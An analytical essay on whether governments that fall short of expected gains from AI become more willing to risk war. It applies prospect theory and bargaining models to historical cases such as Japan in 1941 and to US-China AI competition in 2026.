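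*The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) reports that in the same kind of game, the challenger's decision whether to threaten can be very sensitive to the model's numbers, including very small changes in how the challenger values the status quo. Nobody knows to within a few percentage points what share of AI wealth a government expects, so we can't use these games to predict whether it would issue a threat. The table above is similarly sensitive around 80%, where a small change in expectations or cost removes the deal.

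### What the models leave out

Maresca's paper contains no data. Its examples show what could happen if states behaved like participants in experiments on gambles, and the estimates in the table come from those experiments. It also models war as a single contest in which the winner takes everything, whereas sabotage might only delay a rival by a year. A smaller prize would make disappointed states less eager to fight, but fighting would usually do them less damage too.

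The prize in Maresca's model is also fixed, so the two states can only divide it. In a real AI race, the two governments could shrink the total by cutting each other off from chips and customers, or increase it by sharing research. If a deal increased the total, each could get closer to the amount it had expected without taking anything from the other.

The model's biggest omission is that expectations can change while the states talk. Suppose each state expects 90% and war costs 0.1. No deal is possible at first. If several rounds of talks lower each state's expectation by only 8 points, to 82%, a deal becomes possible, even though their expectations still add up to far more than the whole.

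Shalev's model of repeated bargaining is somewhat encouraging. The players enter each round expecting what they got in the last one, adjusted for their influence on each other, which fades as they become better acquainted. Expectations and outcomes then settle at the one pair that passes his two tests. But his players can't go to war between rounds, and two states might not have time for their expectations to adjust, especially if one thinks its best chance to strike is now.

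Talks can also raise expectations. Shalev considered including the best offer a player had received so far in her reference point, because accepting less after refusing more would feel like a loss. He left it out because it made the game too hard to solve. This effect could matter a lot for states. If a leading country offers its rival 45% of the gains, then makes a breakthrough and cuts the offer to 35%, the rival may refuse a share it would have accepted without the first offer. A cautious leader might open with a low offer to avoid this, but that could convince a suspicious rival that no fair deal is coming.

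## Past powers that fell short of what they expected

No state has yet gone to war because it fell behind in AI, so evidence about how governments react has to come from other disappointments. The closest match is a country whose economy keeps growing, but more slowly than its leaders had planned. Like the imaginary country that expected 200 and got 150, it is richer than before but poorer than its leaders had hoped.

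In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2023) argues that the most dangerous great powers of the past 150 years have been "peaking powers", rising powers whose booms have slowed but not stopped. The boom gave them the means to challenge other states, and the slowdown gives them a reason to do it soon. An essay in The American Interest (2018) had already warned of the country that peaks "before its ambitions have been fulfilled".

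### Rising powers that slow down

Beckley, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, a forerunner of the 2023 article, explains how he chose his cases. He looked for great powers that grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. He found nearly a dozen, and says that none of them quietly accepted slower growth. These are the ones he describes in most detail:

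| Power | Slowdown | What Beckley counts as expansion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Late 19th century | High tariffs, a large navy, war with Spain, seizure of Puerto Rico and the Philippines |
| Russia | Around 1900 | 170,000 troops in Manchuria and parts of Korea |
| Japan | Between the world wars | Conquest |
| Germany | Between the world wars | Conquest |
| France | 1970s | 14,000 troops in former African colonies and a dozen interventions over two decades |
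| Japan | 1970s | Five times as much foreign investment, and sea patrols up to 1,000 miles out |
| Russia | After 2009 | Pressure on neighbours to join its trade bloc, then the annexation of Crimea |

In Beckley's explanation, rapid growth feeds leaders' ambitions and leads citizens to expect more, and the slowdown then disappoints them both. But Beckley also says that growth alarms rivals, who may take advantage once it falters, and that leaders fear unrest and the loss of the patronage that keeps them in power. Those motives don't depend on a reference point, because a ruler who feared a coup might seek an empire even if he didn't feel he had fallen short of what he expected.

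He thinks two conditions decide how violent the expansion will be: how open foreign markets are, and how far the state controls its own economy. All the state-dominated economies that faced closing markets turned to military coercion or conquest. Japan is the most useful comparison, because its growth faltered in the 1930s, when it faced closing markets, and again in the 1970s, when it could buy and sell almost anywhere. It conquered its neighbours the first time and invested in them the second. Disappointment can't explain the difference if Japan was disappointed both times. (The Japan of the 1970s also had American protection and a constitution that renounced war, so open markets may not deserve all the credit.)

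Who governs seems to matter too. In *The Dangers of Peak China*, his summary of the study, Beckley notes that American Republicans in the late 19th century wanted protected markets overseas, while Democrats, facing the same slowing economy, cut tariffs and naval building whenever they held power.

The biggest weakness is what Beckley counts as expansion. He puts tariffs and foreign investment in the same column as the invasion of Poland. Of the seven cases in the table, only interwar Japan and interwar Germany started a war with another great power. Almost any great power would have done something in the right-hand column over ten years, whatever its growth rate, and Britain and France were also seizing colonies in the 1880s and 1890s. Beckley does compare some countries with their own past, noting that Russia relied on trade and investment in the Far East before its boom ended. To show that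 slowdowns cause aggression, he would also need to compare these powers with ones that kept growing.

Other critics doubt the analogies. Beckley and the historian Hal Brands applied the argument to China in their 2022 book *Danger Zone*, which likens the coming decade to the years before 1914 and 1941. A reviewer in Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed the attention to a China that is levelling off, but thought the conclusions about war were open to challenge. In Foreign Policy's *China Is a Declining Power*, Brands and Beckley also cite ancient Athens, which they say grew belligerent because it feared losing ground to Sparta. Thucydides, the main source for the war between them, gave nearly the opposite explanation, blaming the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Beckley has since become more cautious, telling Tufts Now (2026) that a world without surging new powers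 might be less contentious, though it could go either way.

### Japan in 1941

Prospect theorists have studied Japan's decision to attack the United States more closely than any other case, partly because Japan's leaders kept minutes. Japan had annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded China in 1937. In August 1940 its government proclaimed a Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, a Japanese-led bloc that would also include Southeast Asia. The oil of the Dutch East Indies and the tin and rubber of Malaya would free Japan from its dependence on American supplies.

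In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets. American officials used the freeze to stop all trade. Jeffrey Record calculates in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009) that this cut off 80% of Japan's oil and, together with British and Dutch measures, between half and three quarters of its foreign trade. Japan's oil stockpile would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use. In September the head of the planning board told the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following summer, even with strict controls on civilian use. To get the trade back, Japan would have to withdraw from Indochina and China.

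The embargo took away something Japan already had, and Washington was demanding that Japan give up something else it held. Southeast Asia was the only thing in dispute that Japan expected to gain but did not yet have. This makes 1941 a poor match for a shortfall in AI wealth, where nobody yet has most of what is at stake.

The leaders largely understood that their chances were poor. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in a second or third year. The military's briefing paper for the emperor described an American surrender as almost impossible. The military hoped that early victories, or the fall of Britain, would turn American opinion against the war.

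Nobody in these discussions gave a percentage, but suppose they thought Japan had a 10% chance of winning. Leaders who went by the average outcome would fight only if giving in was more than 90% as bad as defeat. Leaders who judged likely losses as Tversky and Kahneman's median participant did would fight if it was more than about 78% as bad. Prospect theory therefore changes the decision only if giving in was between about 78% and 90% as bad as defeat.

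Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, put it above the range when he told the September conference that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted. Anyone who believed that would fight at almost any odds, with or without loss aversion. It is harder to explain why the leaders thought submission would be so terrible. Japan lost its whole empire in 1945 and went on to the boom whose end in the 1970s is one of Beckley's cases. But that boom depended on open markets, which nobody in Tokyo could count on in 1941.

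### Whose loss, and measured from where

A reference point could explain why submission looked like ruin. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, coded the transcripts of the leaders' meetings before the war. The riskiness of the policies leaders recommended varied systematically with their reference points, and the group as a whole saw a choice between losses. This is better evidence than the decision alone because it compares people who had the same oil figures. But some may have chosen a frame to suit a policy they already wanted, as Levy warned of politicians in general.

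Tomonori Kobayashi (小林, 2025), in *プロスペクト理論からみた対米開戦*, a Japanese study of the same decision, reports that Levi and Whyte measured Japan's losses relative to the planned Co-Prosperity Sphere. He objects that they used only the minutes from July to December 1941, when negotiations with Washington were already failing and pressure to agree could have produced the same kind of statements. He also objects that they treated the participants as a single decision-maker, although the army, the navy and the civilian ministers had different interests.

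Kobayashi's own account focuses on the army, which he thinks made war inevitable by refusing to leave China. He sets its reference point at its position in late November 1941, when it received the final American terms. Measured from there, full withdrawal was a certain loss. Hideki Tojo, a general who had become prime minister in October, had told the emperor that month that Japan had sent a million men to China, left well over 100,000 families bereaved and spent tens of billions, and that all this had to bear fruit.

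Both studies explain the war by Japan's losses, but one measures those losses from an empire Japan had only planned and the other from what it actually held. This is the circularity that Levy complained of. Kobayashi also overstates his case when he calls war the army's inevitable choice, because he describes prospect theory as capturing only general tendencies.

His history of the army's earlier decisions is closer to the claim about AI. Army planners had expected Manchuria to supply the raw materials for a long war, but its main industry was soybeans, and it yielded less iron ore, coal and oil than they had hoped. They responded by trying to take control of north China from 1935, and full-scale war followed in 1937. In 1938 the general staff planned to start withdrawing troops from China if the war hadn't ended by 1940, but it gave way when commanders in the field objected. So the army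 twice fell short of what it had expected and committed more both times. But it also still lacked the raw materials, and that alone might explain its decisions.

### Calculation without disappointment

The strongest rival explanation is the trade-expectations theory that the political scientist Dale Copeland set out in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Beckley cites Copeland's work on both Japan and Germany. In this theory, leaders of states that depend on foreign trade have a strong reason to keep the peace if they expect the trade to continue. If they expect a rival to cut it off, peace is worth much less to them and war becomes more attractive, even at poor odds.

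Suppose a state has an income of 100 with trade and 40 without. War offers a 40% chance of 100 and a 60% chance of 20, which is 52 on average. Leaders who expect to keep trading stay at peace, because 100 is better than 52, but those who expect an embargo go to war, because 52 is better than 40. Their hopes from ten years earlier don't affect either decision.

Japan also had the ordinary preventive motive for war. In late 1941 its navy had 70% of the tonnage of the United States Navy. Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, because American shipyards were building much faster. If war was coming anyway, Japan's chances were better in 1941 than they would be later. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Record draws on, therefore considers the decision to go to war rational by the usual standard. He describes a long, agonized debate between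 two repugnant alternatives.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, reach a similar result with a formal theory that also doesn't require anyone to feel a loss. A stronger state that fears a weaker one's economic growth may try to hold it back, and the weaker state may prefer war even while still rising. They find that the danger of war is greater when the weaker state has a small sphere of influence and when institutions do little to restrain the stronger one.

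Copeland uses "expectation" to mean the leaders' present forecast, while in the claim about AI it means an earlier forecast that the present one has failed to match. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a state whose forecast has fallen but is still better than war.

Suppose the state in the example learns that its trade will shrink and leave it with an income of 60. Leaders who compare expected incomes stay at peace, because war is worth only 52. Leaders who had counted on 100 see peace as a sure loss of 40 and war as a 60% chance of losing 80. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, they would risk up to a 64% chance of losing 80, so they fight. Japan under the embargo was more like a state that expects 40 from peace. Both theories predict war in that case, so it doesn't show which is right. The slowdowns of the 1970s are better tests, because France and Japan were growing more slowly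 than before but still had far more to gain from peace than from a great war. Neither started one.

### What the Japanese documents can still show

The minutes and memoirs from 1941 do contain some evidence that bears on the dispute, even though the war itself fits both theories.

In November, Japan's leaders offered not to advance beyond Indochina if the United States restored trade, guaranteed their oil, helped them gain access to the resources of the Dutch East Indies and stopped interfering in China. They were willing to give up the conquest they had planned but wanted to keep the one they had already made. This fits Copeland's account, and it also fits the idea that they measured gains and losses from what they held. It fits less well with the idea that they measured from the full Co-Prosperity Sphere. However, Record thinks Roosevelt could never have accepted these terms, so the offer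 may have been easy to make.

Japan's ambassador in Washington proposed returning to the position before July, with Japanese troops out of southern Indochina and American oil flowing again. The heads of the American army and navy supported some such arrangement to gain time, but Washington did not agree to it. Accepting the proposal would have been a better test of Japan's motives, because if Japan had still gone south, trade could hardly have been the main motive.

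Timing is another clue, because feelings of loss should fade as leaders get used to a new situation, whereas a calculation based on oil becomes more urgent as reserves run down. Fumimaro Konoe, Japan's prime minister until October 1941, describes in *Memoirs of Prince Konoye* a meeting that April at which government and military leaders favoured accepting an American proposal for a settlement. The high command admitted then that it was not ready to advance south and was not confident that an advance would succeed. By July the leaders had approved the move into southern Indochina even at the risk of war with the United States, and by November they had set a deadline for war.

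Japan's leaders became more willing to take risks as their prospects worsened, and this continued for months after the embargo. That pattern fits shrinking oil stocks better than a fading grievance, though a few months may be too short for anyone to get used to losing an empire. Konoe wrote his account after leaving office, so he had a motive to make himself look peaceable. The leaders also disagreed with one another that autumn. In a document from 12 October held by JACAR, a Japanese archive of Asian historical records, the foreign minister still saw room for an agreement.

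The most useful evidence would be officials' forecasts from before July 1941. It would be hard to explain by calculation alone if the officials who had expected most from the resources of the south became the keenest on war after the embargo, while colleagues who had the same oil figures but had expected less held back. Levi and Whyte's transcripts begin too late to include these forecasts.

### Germany before 1914

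Germany may also have fallen short of what it expected before 1914. Its leaders had spent years demanding the standing of a world power, and by 1912 they were losing the naval race with Britain. But its generals' case for war was mostly about Russia. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that the army's chief of staff told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its rearmament within two or three years, and that Germany should fight before then.

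This is the commitment problem in its simplest form. The argument would have been just as strong for a Germany that had never hoped to become a world power. Disappointment may have made ministers more willing to listen to the generals, but historians can explain what the generals wanted without it. Germany's economy was also still growing strongly, so 1914 isn't a good example of a slowdown, although *Danger Zone* relies on it as a precedent.

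Rothman (2011), in *Domestic Politics and Prospect Theory in International Conflict*, applied prospect theory and theories of domestic politics to an earlier Japanese decision for war, the 1904 attack on Russia. The result was again discouraging for psychological explanations, which he concluded could only partly account for such decisions.

### Powers that gave way

In *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 16 cases since 1870 of a great power declining relative to its rivals. According to a review in Defense One (2018), they found that aggression was the exception, and that Germany was the only state that became more aggressive. They also found that being democratic or authoritarian made no difference to whether a state's decline involved war.

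The reviewer had doubts about the sample because Britain was the declining power in six of the 16 cases. The study may mostly show that Britain managed its decline well, and the ten cases from other countries are a small sample.

MacDonald and Parent's finding doesn't directly contradict Beckley's, because they studied established powers that others were overtaking, while he studied countries that had been growing fast. Beckley thinks declining powers often retrench because they have to stay solvent, while peaking powers still have the means to gamble. The difference would also make sense if expectations set the reference point. Britain's lead shrank over decades, so its governments had time to adjust to each step, whereas a country that has just had a boom may still be planning on boom-time growth. But this explanation came after the results, and anyone could have written the opposite one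 if Britain had fought.

I would not put much weight on any of these lists. A dozen cases is a small number, and they aren't independent. Interwar Japan and Germany suffered the same world depression and fought in the same war, and Russia and Japan each appear twice in the table. The cases also differ in markets, weapons, regimes and allies, so there are more possible causes than countries to test them on. None of the studies measured what leaders had expected before the bad news arrived. Beckley infers it from the boom, but a government can enjoy a boom without assuming that it will last. At best, these cases show that a great power in trouble sometimes takes terrible risks, which the ordinary theories also predict.

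### Lost land and missed gains

Most governments that lose something they already hold make little of it, though such a visible grievance should make them the easiest to provoke. *My Country is Occupied* (Carter 2023) counts 126 of the world's 195 states as having lost territory, but finds that mainstream politicians seldom try to mobilize people over it the way Vladimir Putin did before invading Ukraine.

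Perry Carter thinks the way politicians talk about lost territory matters more than the loss itself. Some dwell on a golden age when the nation was whole and on who is to blame for its end. This puts the reference point in the past, so even a good outcome today feels like a loss. Others talk about how to get the land back, which puts the reference point in the present and makes recovery a possible gain. Under prospect theory, the nostalgic story should make people more willing to take risks than the practical one, even if the practical one sounds more warlike.

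He tested this with survey experiments in Romania, where nationalists want to reunite the country with Moldova. Stories about past loss made people more tolerant of options with unknown odds, such as expensive prestige projects or parties of political outsiders. People who said in June 2020 that they cared about lost territory were also much more likely to vote that December for a new nationalist party, which won about 9% of the vote. Voting for an outsider is very different from starting a war, but the experiments show that people can take their reference point from a past that few living people remember.

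A leader whose country had lost the race for AI wealth could not point to an old map or a golden age, because the wealth was only expected. The leader would have to persuade people that they had been robbed of something they never had. If the leader said the country could still catch up, Carter's reasoning suggests that people would become more cautious, because they would judge gains and losses against what they have now.

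A government that had already spent heavily on the AI race would feel a loss more easily. Tojo's appeal to the emperor was about the men and money Japan had already put into China, and the politicians in Sheffer's study were also reluctant to abandon a costly project. If a state built data centres and power stations for a market it then failed to win, its leaders might care more about those real losses than about the forecast that had justified the building.

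## What the United States and China expect from AI, and whether that explains their risk-taking

Leaders in the United States and China are forming their expectations of AI now, so researchers can still record those expectations before any bad news arrives, which is no longer possible for the historical cases. Most of the available evidence is speeches and published plans, and many of the speakers wanted something from their audience.

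### What Washington expects

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. In the opening, quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), the White House described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It added that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This expectation is high but vague. The passage gives no figure for the American share of the benefits, so it can't be used to calculate a shortfall.

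Officials kept up this language through 2026. In July President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China "substantially" and would stay ahead, according to *Trump Says US Leads China Substantially in AI Race* (2026). In August he said it was ahead "by a lot", according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should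 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

All of them treated being ahead as the normal position, so the American reference point seems to be a lead. But the United States is already ahead and expects to stay ahead, so we can't tell from these statements whether its leaders measure gains and losses from what they have or from what they expect. Kőszegi and Rabin had the same difficulty with the classic experiments.

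US officials have also disagreed about what an AI lead is for. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces two answers. Under President Biden, officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance. Trump's advisers are divided. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sacks was describing market share, which a country could fail to win even with the best models. That goal is closer to a share of AI wealth than anything else these officials described.

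There are good reasons to discount some of this. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told the publication Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have at least as much reason as the politicians Levy describes to frame an issue in whatever way suits them.

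The Action Plan has a related weakness. The White House used the race to justify removing regulation, so the expectation and the risk-taking come from the same document. Arbel and Tokson also quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want. Using such statements to explain the risk-taking would be the circular argument Levy described.

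Officials speaking anonymously provide somewhat better evidence. At the end of Biden's term, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with his senior team came back to China, and that every move aimed to keep China from getting there first. Both parties share the concern. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, warned that a country that fell behind on AI would "fall behind everywhere". *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that two Republicans, Brian Mast and Jim Banks, worried in June 2026 about China eroding the US lead. So the wish to stay ahead is probably sincere, even if some of the people who encourage it are not.

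Budgets would be harder to fake, but the big investments in AI in the United States are private. The Pentagon's request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Goldman Sachs projected that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026 (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). If AI revenue disappoints, shareholders will feel it before government officials do. The government would mostly hear about it from lobbyists, who would have good reason to blame China.

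The American public doesn't seem to expect a windfall from AI either. About eight in ten Americans are concerned about security threats from AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), and large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents want more regulation. These answers measure worries, so they are weak evidence of what people hope to gain. Still, people who mainly worry about AI are unlikely to feel a loss when another country gets some of the economic gains. A president who wanted their support for a confrontation would do better to appeal to their fears.

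### What Beijing expects

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that plan, according to Transformer. Later Chinese documents are more modest. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that speeds up many sectors, rather than AGI.

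China's actions fit the documents. Its government hasn't brought the country's computing power under central control, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. This is better evidence than a speech, because a government that badly wanted AGI would greatly hinder its own effort by faking indifference this way.

Chinese leaders have long blamed the country's weakness in the 19th century partly on missing the industrial revolution, and some of what they say about AI echoes that history. China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. In July 2026 Xi Jinping warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and said AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',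 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports both of Xi's remarks.

A government that thinks this way mainly wants to avoid missing out again. It could accept having the second-best models if its factories and hospitals used AI as widely as anyone else's. Exclusion would hurt much more, because it would repeat an old loss. If Carter's results from Romania also apply to China, Chinese leaders could make the public readier to take risks by describing the missed revolution as theft.

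Not everyone accepts this picture. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, write that both countries see the competition as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. The Transformer article's author isn't a neutral judge, since she also co-wrote a paper arguing that the American technology industry used the story of a race to get the policies it wanted. Rendall and colleagues agree with her that China doesn't seem to be trying to reach superintelligence first, but they limit the claim to what China says and does in public, which would look the same if it had a well-hidden programme.

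China's reference point is probably national income, together with a strong wish not to be shut out. Americans who assume that China wants a lead may be projecting their own reference point onto it.

### How large the gap is

By late 2026 the United States was ahead on most measures that matter for building advanced AI.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | Ahead by six or seven months | Behind by the same |
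| Share of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Six companies earn about a tenth as much |
| Big technology companies' projected investment, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |

The figures for computing power and revenue come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and company data. The investment figures come from Heffernan. Volz and Metz report that Western experts put the lead in models at around six months, and TIME cites an average of seven months.

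The gap in chips is also widening. According to Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States got 60–63% of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Smuggled chips may already account for a third of China's computing power.

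Chinese companies' models are much better than those figures suggest, partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training, which should have put it 13 months ahead. Distillation closes roughly half of that gap, leaving an actual lead of about six and a half months. China also has far more electricity to spare. Heffernan reports that cheap Chinese models often top the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

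Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its abilities are often wrong. Leaders therefore have some freedom to choose which gap they react to. For example, American hawks can worry that their country's lead is only six months, while Chinese hawks can focus on the United States' seven-to-one advantage in computing power.

### Does either country face a shortfall?

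The table applies the four most likely reference points to the position in late 2026.

| Reference point | How it looks to Washington | How it looks to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A lead | Neutral, with a danger of loss | A loss |
| Parity | A gain | A loss, especially in chips |
| National income | A gain from the investment boom, if the revenue follows | A gain, if AI spreads through industry |
| Security | Fairly safe, with some worry about cyberattacks | Safe while its nuclear deterrent is secure |

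The United States is roughly where it expected to be. Its companies have the best models, and its share of computing power is growing. Its clearest shortfall is implied by the 13-month estimate. Anyone who expected the advantage in chips to carry over fully into models has only half the lead they expected, and can blame China for the difference. The House committee that Chan addressed called its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". People usually resent a theft more than narrowly losing a race, so this shortfall could become a real grievance.

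The American response has been fairly cautious so far. In July 2026 the administration was investigating whether Chinese companies had trained their models on American ones. In November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. These measures put pressure on China at little risk to the United States. The government has also eased the controls at times and let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence, which a country determined to win no matter what probably wouldn't have done.

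The United States could more easily fall short of Sacks's goal. If the world uses cheap Chinese models that anyone can download, the United States could have the best laboratories and still lose the market its officials wanted. Of the possible American shortfalls, this one most resembles the one in the claim about AI wealth, because it concerns who collects the income.

China's shortfall is larger if its leaders measure from a lead or from parity. Its 2017 plan called for it to be a world leader by 2030, but that phrase is vague enough that officials could claim success based on the country's patents, robots or widely used open models. A vague target protects a government from disappointment in a way that a specific one, such as 40% of the world's AI revenue, would not.

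The chip controls are a different kind of loss, because Chinese companies could buy advanced chips freely until the United States began restricting them in October 2022. The closest precedent is the 1941 embargo on Japan, but the differences are large. China isn't running out of anything it needs to keep its armed forces moving. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy because it wants to build its own chip industry, although he thinks Chinese chips are many years behind.

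So far China has mostly responded in ways that risk little. Its companies distil American models, and smugglers bring in chips. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies sent its models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China's embassy has called similar accusations against one of the three, Moonshot AI, entirely unfounded. If the accusations are true, the behaviour fits the earlier calculation that a shortfall makes low-risk, deniable action more attractive. But companies may also copy good products because copying is cheap, whether or not anyone feels a loss.

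The United States leads China in AI and takes more risks with AI itself. American officials have argued for speed over regulation, while Chinese officials have repeatedly called for more oversight. In September, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework". China's caution may be tactical, since a trailing country has an interest in rules that slow the leader. Even so, the simple claim that the country that falls behind gambles doesn't describe 2026 well.

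Relations also don't look like a prelude to war. Trump and Xi met three times that year, and in November they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they left their disputes over AI chips unresolved. The claim predicts this calm if neither side now faces a painful shortfall, but almost every other theory predicts it too.

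### Fear of domination

Current accounts of the AI race explain risk-taking without a reference point, usually by the fear that Katzke and Futerman describe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, gives the same motive. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was "lagging behind a rival".

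"Lagging behind" could mean two things. If it means that the rival can dictate terms, fear explains the gamble. But if it only means being second, the country might still be rich and safe, and its leaders would need some other reason, perhaps disappointed expectations, to prefer a 10% risk of catastrophe to second place.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that fear would lead to a preventive war. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, so they wouldn't attack to prevent it. They might also find it hard to justify risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of the world's advanced chips also come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race could help turn a crisis there into a war. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United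 States to chip supply disruptions, which gives Beijing some reason for restraint.

They also worry that fear could be dangerous even if it doesn't lead to an attack. A weaker state that was losing ground might hand its nuclear launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. The agreement between Trump and Xi should make this less likely, if both keep to it.

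Fearon takes the opposite view in a 2025 collection of essays from RAND, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and asks how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Arbel and Tokson agree with Fearon about deterrence, noting that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt with cyberattacks. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage thinks unbridled competition invites disaster, while Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable.

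If Fearon is right and leaders believe him, fear of domination should fade, leaving any grievance over lost wealth as a separate cause of conflict. If he is wrong, that fear would be strong enough to cause conflict on its own, whatever the losers had expected. Even unjustified doubts about deterrence could do harm, since leaders who think their weapons are vulnerable may be quick to use them.

### When second place is ruinous

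Tan's *The Suicide Region* argues that the pressure to race comes from the loser's payoff. If coming second is bad enough, racing can be worth a real risk of catastrophe. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

Let a state's present position be worth 0. Winning the race is worth 100, an AI catastrophe that strikes everyone is worth −500, and second place is worth L. If both states race, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. If one holds back while the other races, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%, and the state that held back comes second. Its choice is then:

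- race: 0.2 × (−500) + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × L = −60 + 0.4L
- hold back: 0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × L = −50 + 0.9L

Racing is better only if L is below −20. A state that would be richer in second place than it is today should therefore hold back, but one that expects to come under its rival's control should race, even though racing doubles the risk of catastrophe. The choice also depends on the rival, which is racing anyway, so holding back removes only half the danger.

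Expectations can enter this model through L, the value of second place. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, without probability weighting, leaders who had counted on a gain of 50 would race if L was below about −17, while leaders who had expected a gain of only 10 would race if it was below about −37. If second place was moderately worse than the present, for example −25, only the first group would race. If it was better than the present, both would hold back, however disappointed the first group was.

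On these numbers, a shortfall makes a dangerous race somewhat more likely but is not enough to cause one. Catastrophe is also a loss, and it looks worse to leaders who had expected a lot. Diminishing sensitivity has the opposite effect, because it reduces the felt size of the catastrophe more than that of smaller losses. Leaders who had expected 50 therefore end up close to the −20 of leaders with no reference point. Leaders who had expected little are unusual because they are much more cautious than the ordinary calculation would make them.

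### Two other pressures

In another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. Suppose that each state gets 60 if both hold back and 40 if both race. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each state then gets more by racing, whether the other holds back (90 rather than 60) or races (40 rather than 10).

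A reference point affects how good or bad each outcome feels, but a larger amount always feels better than a smaller one, so racing stays the better choice whatever a country's leaders expect. This model also predicts that the country ahead will race as hard as the one behind, which is roughly how the United States has behaved.

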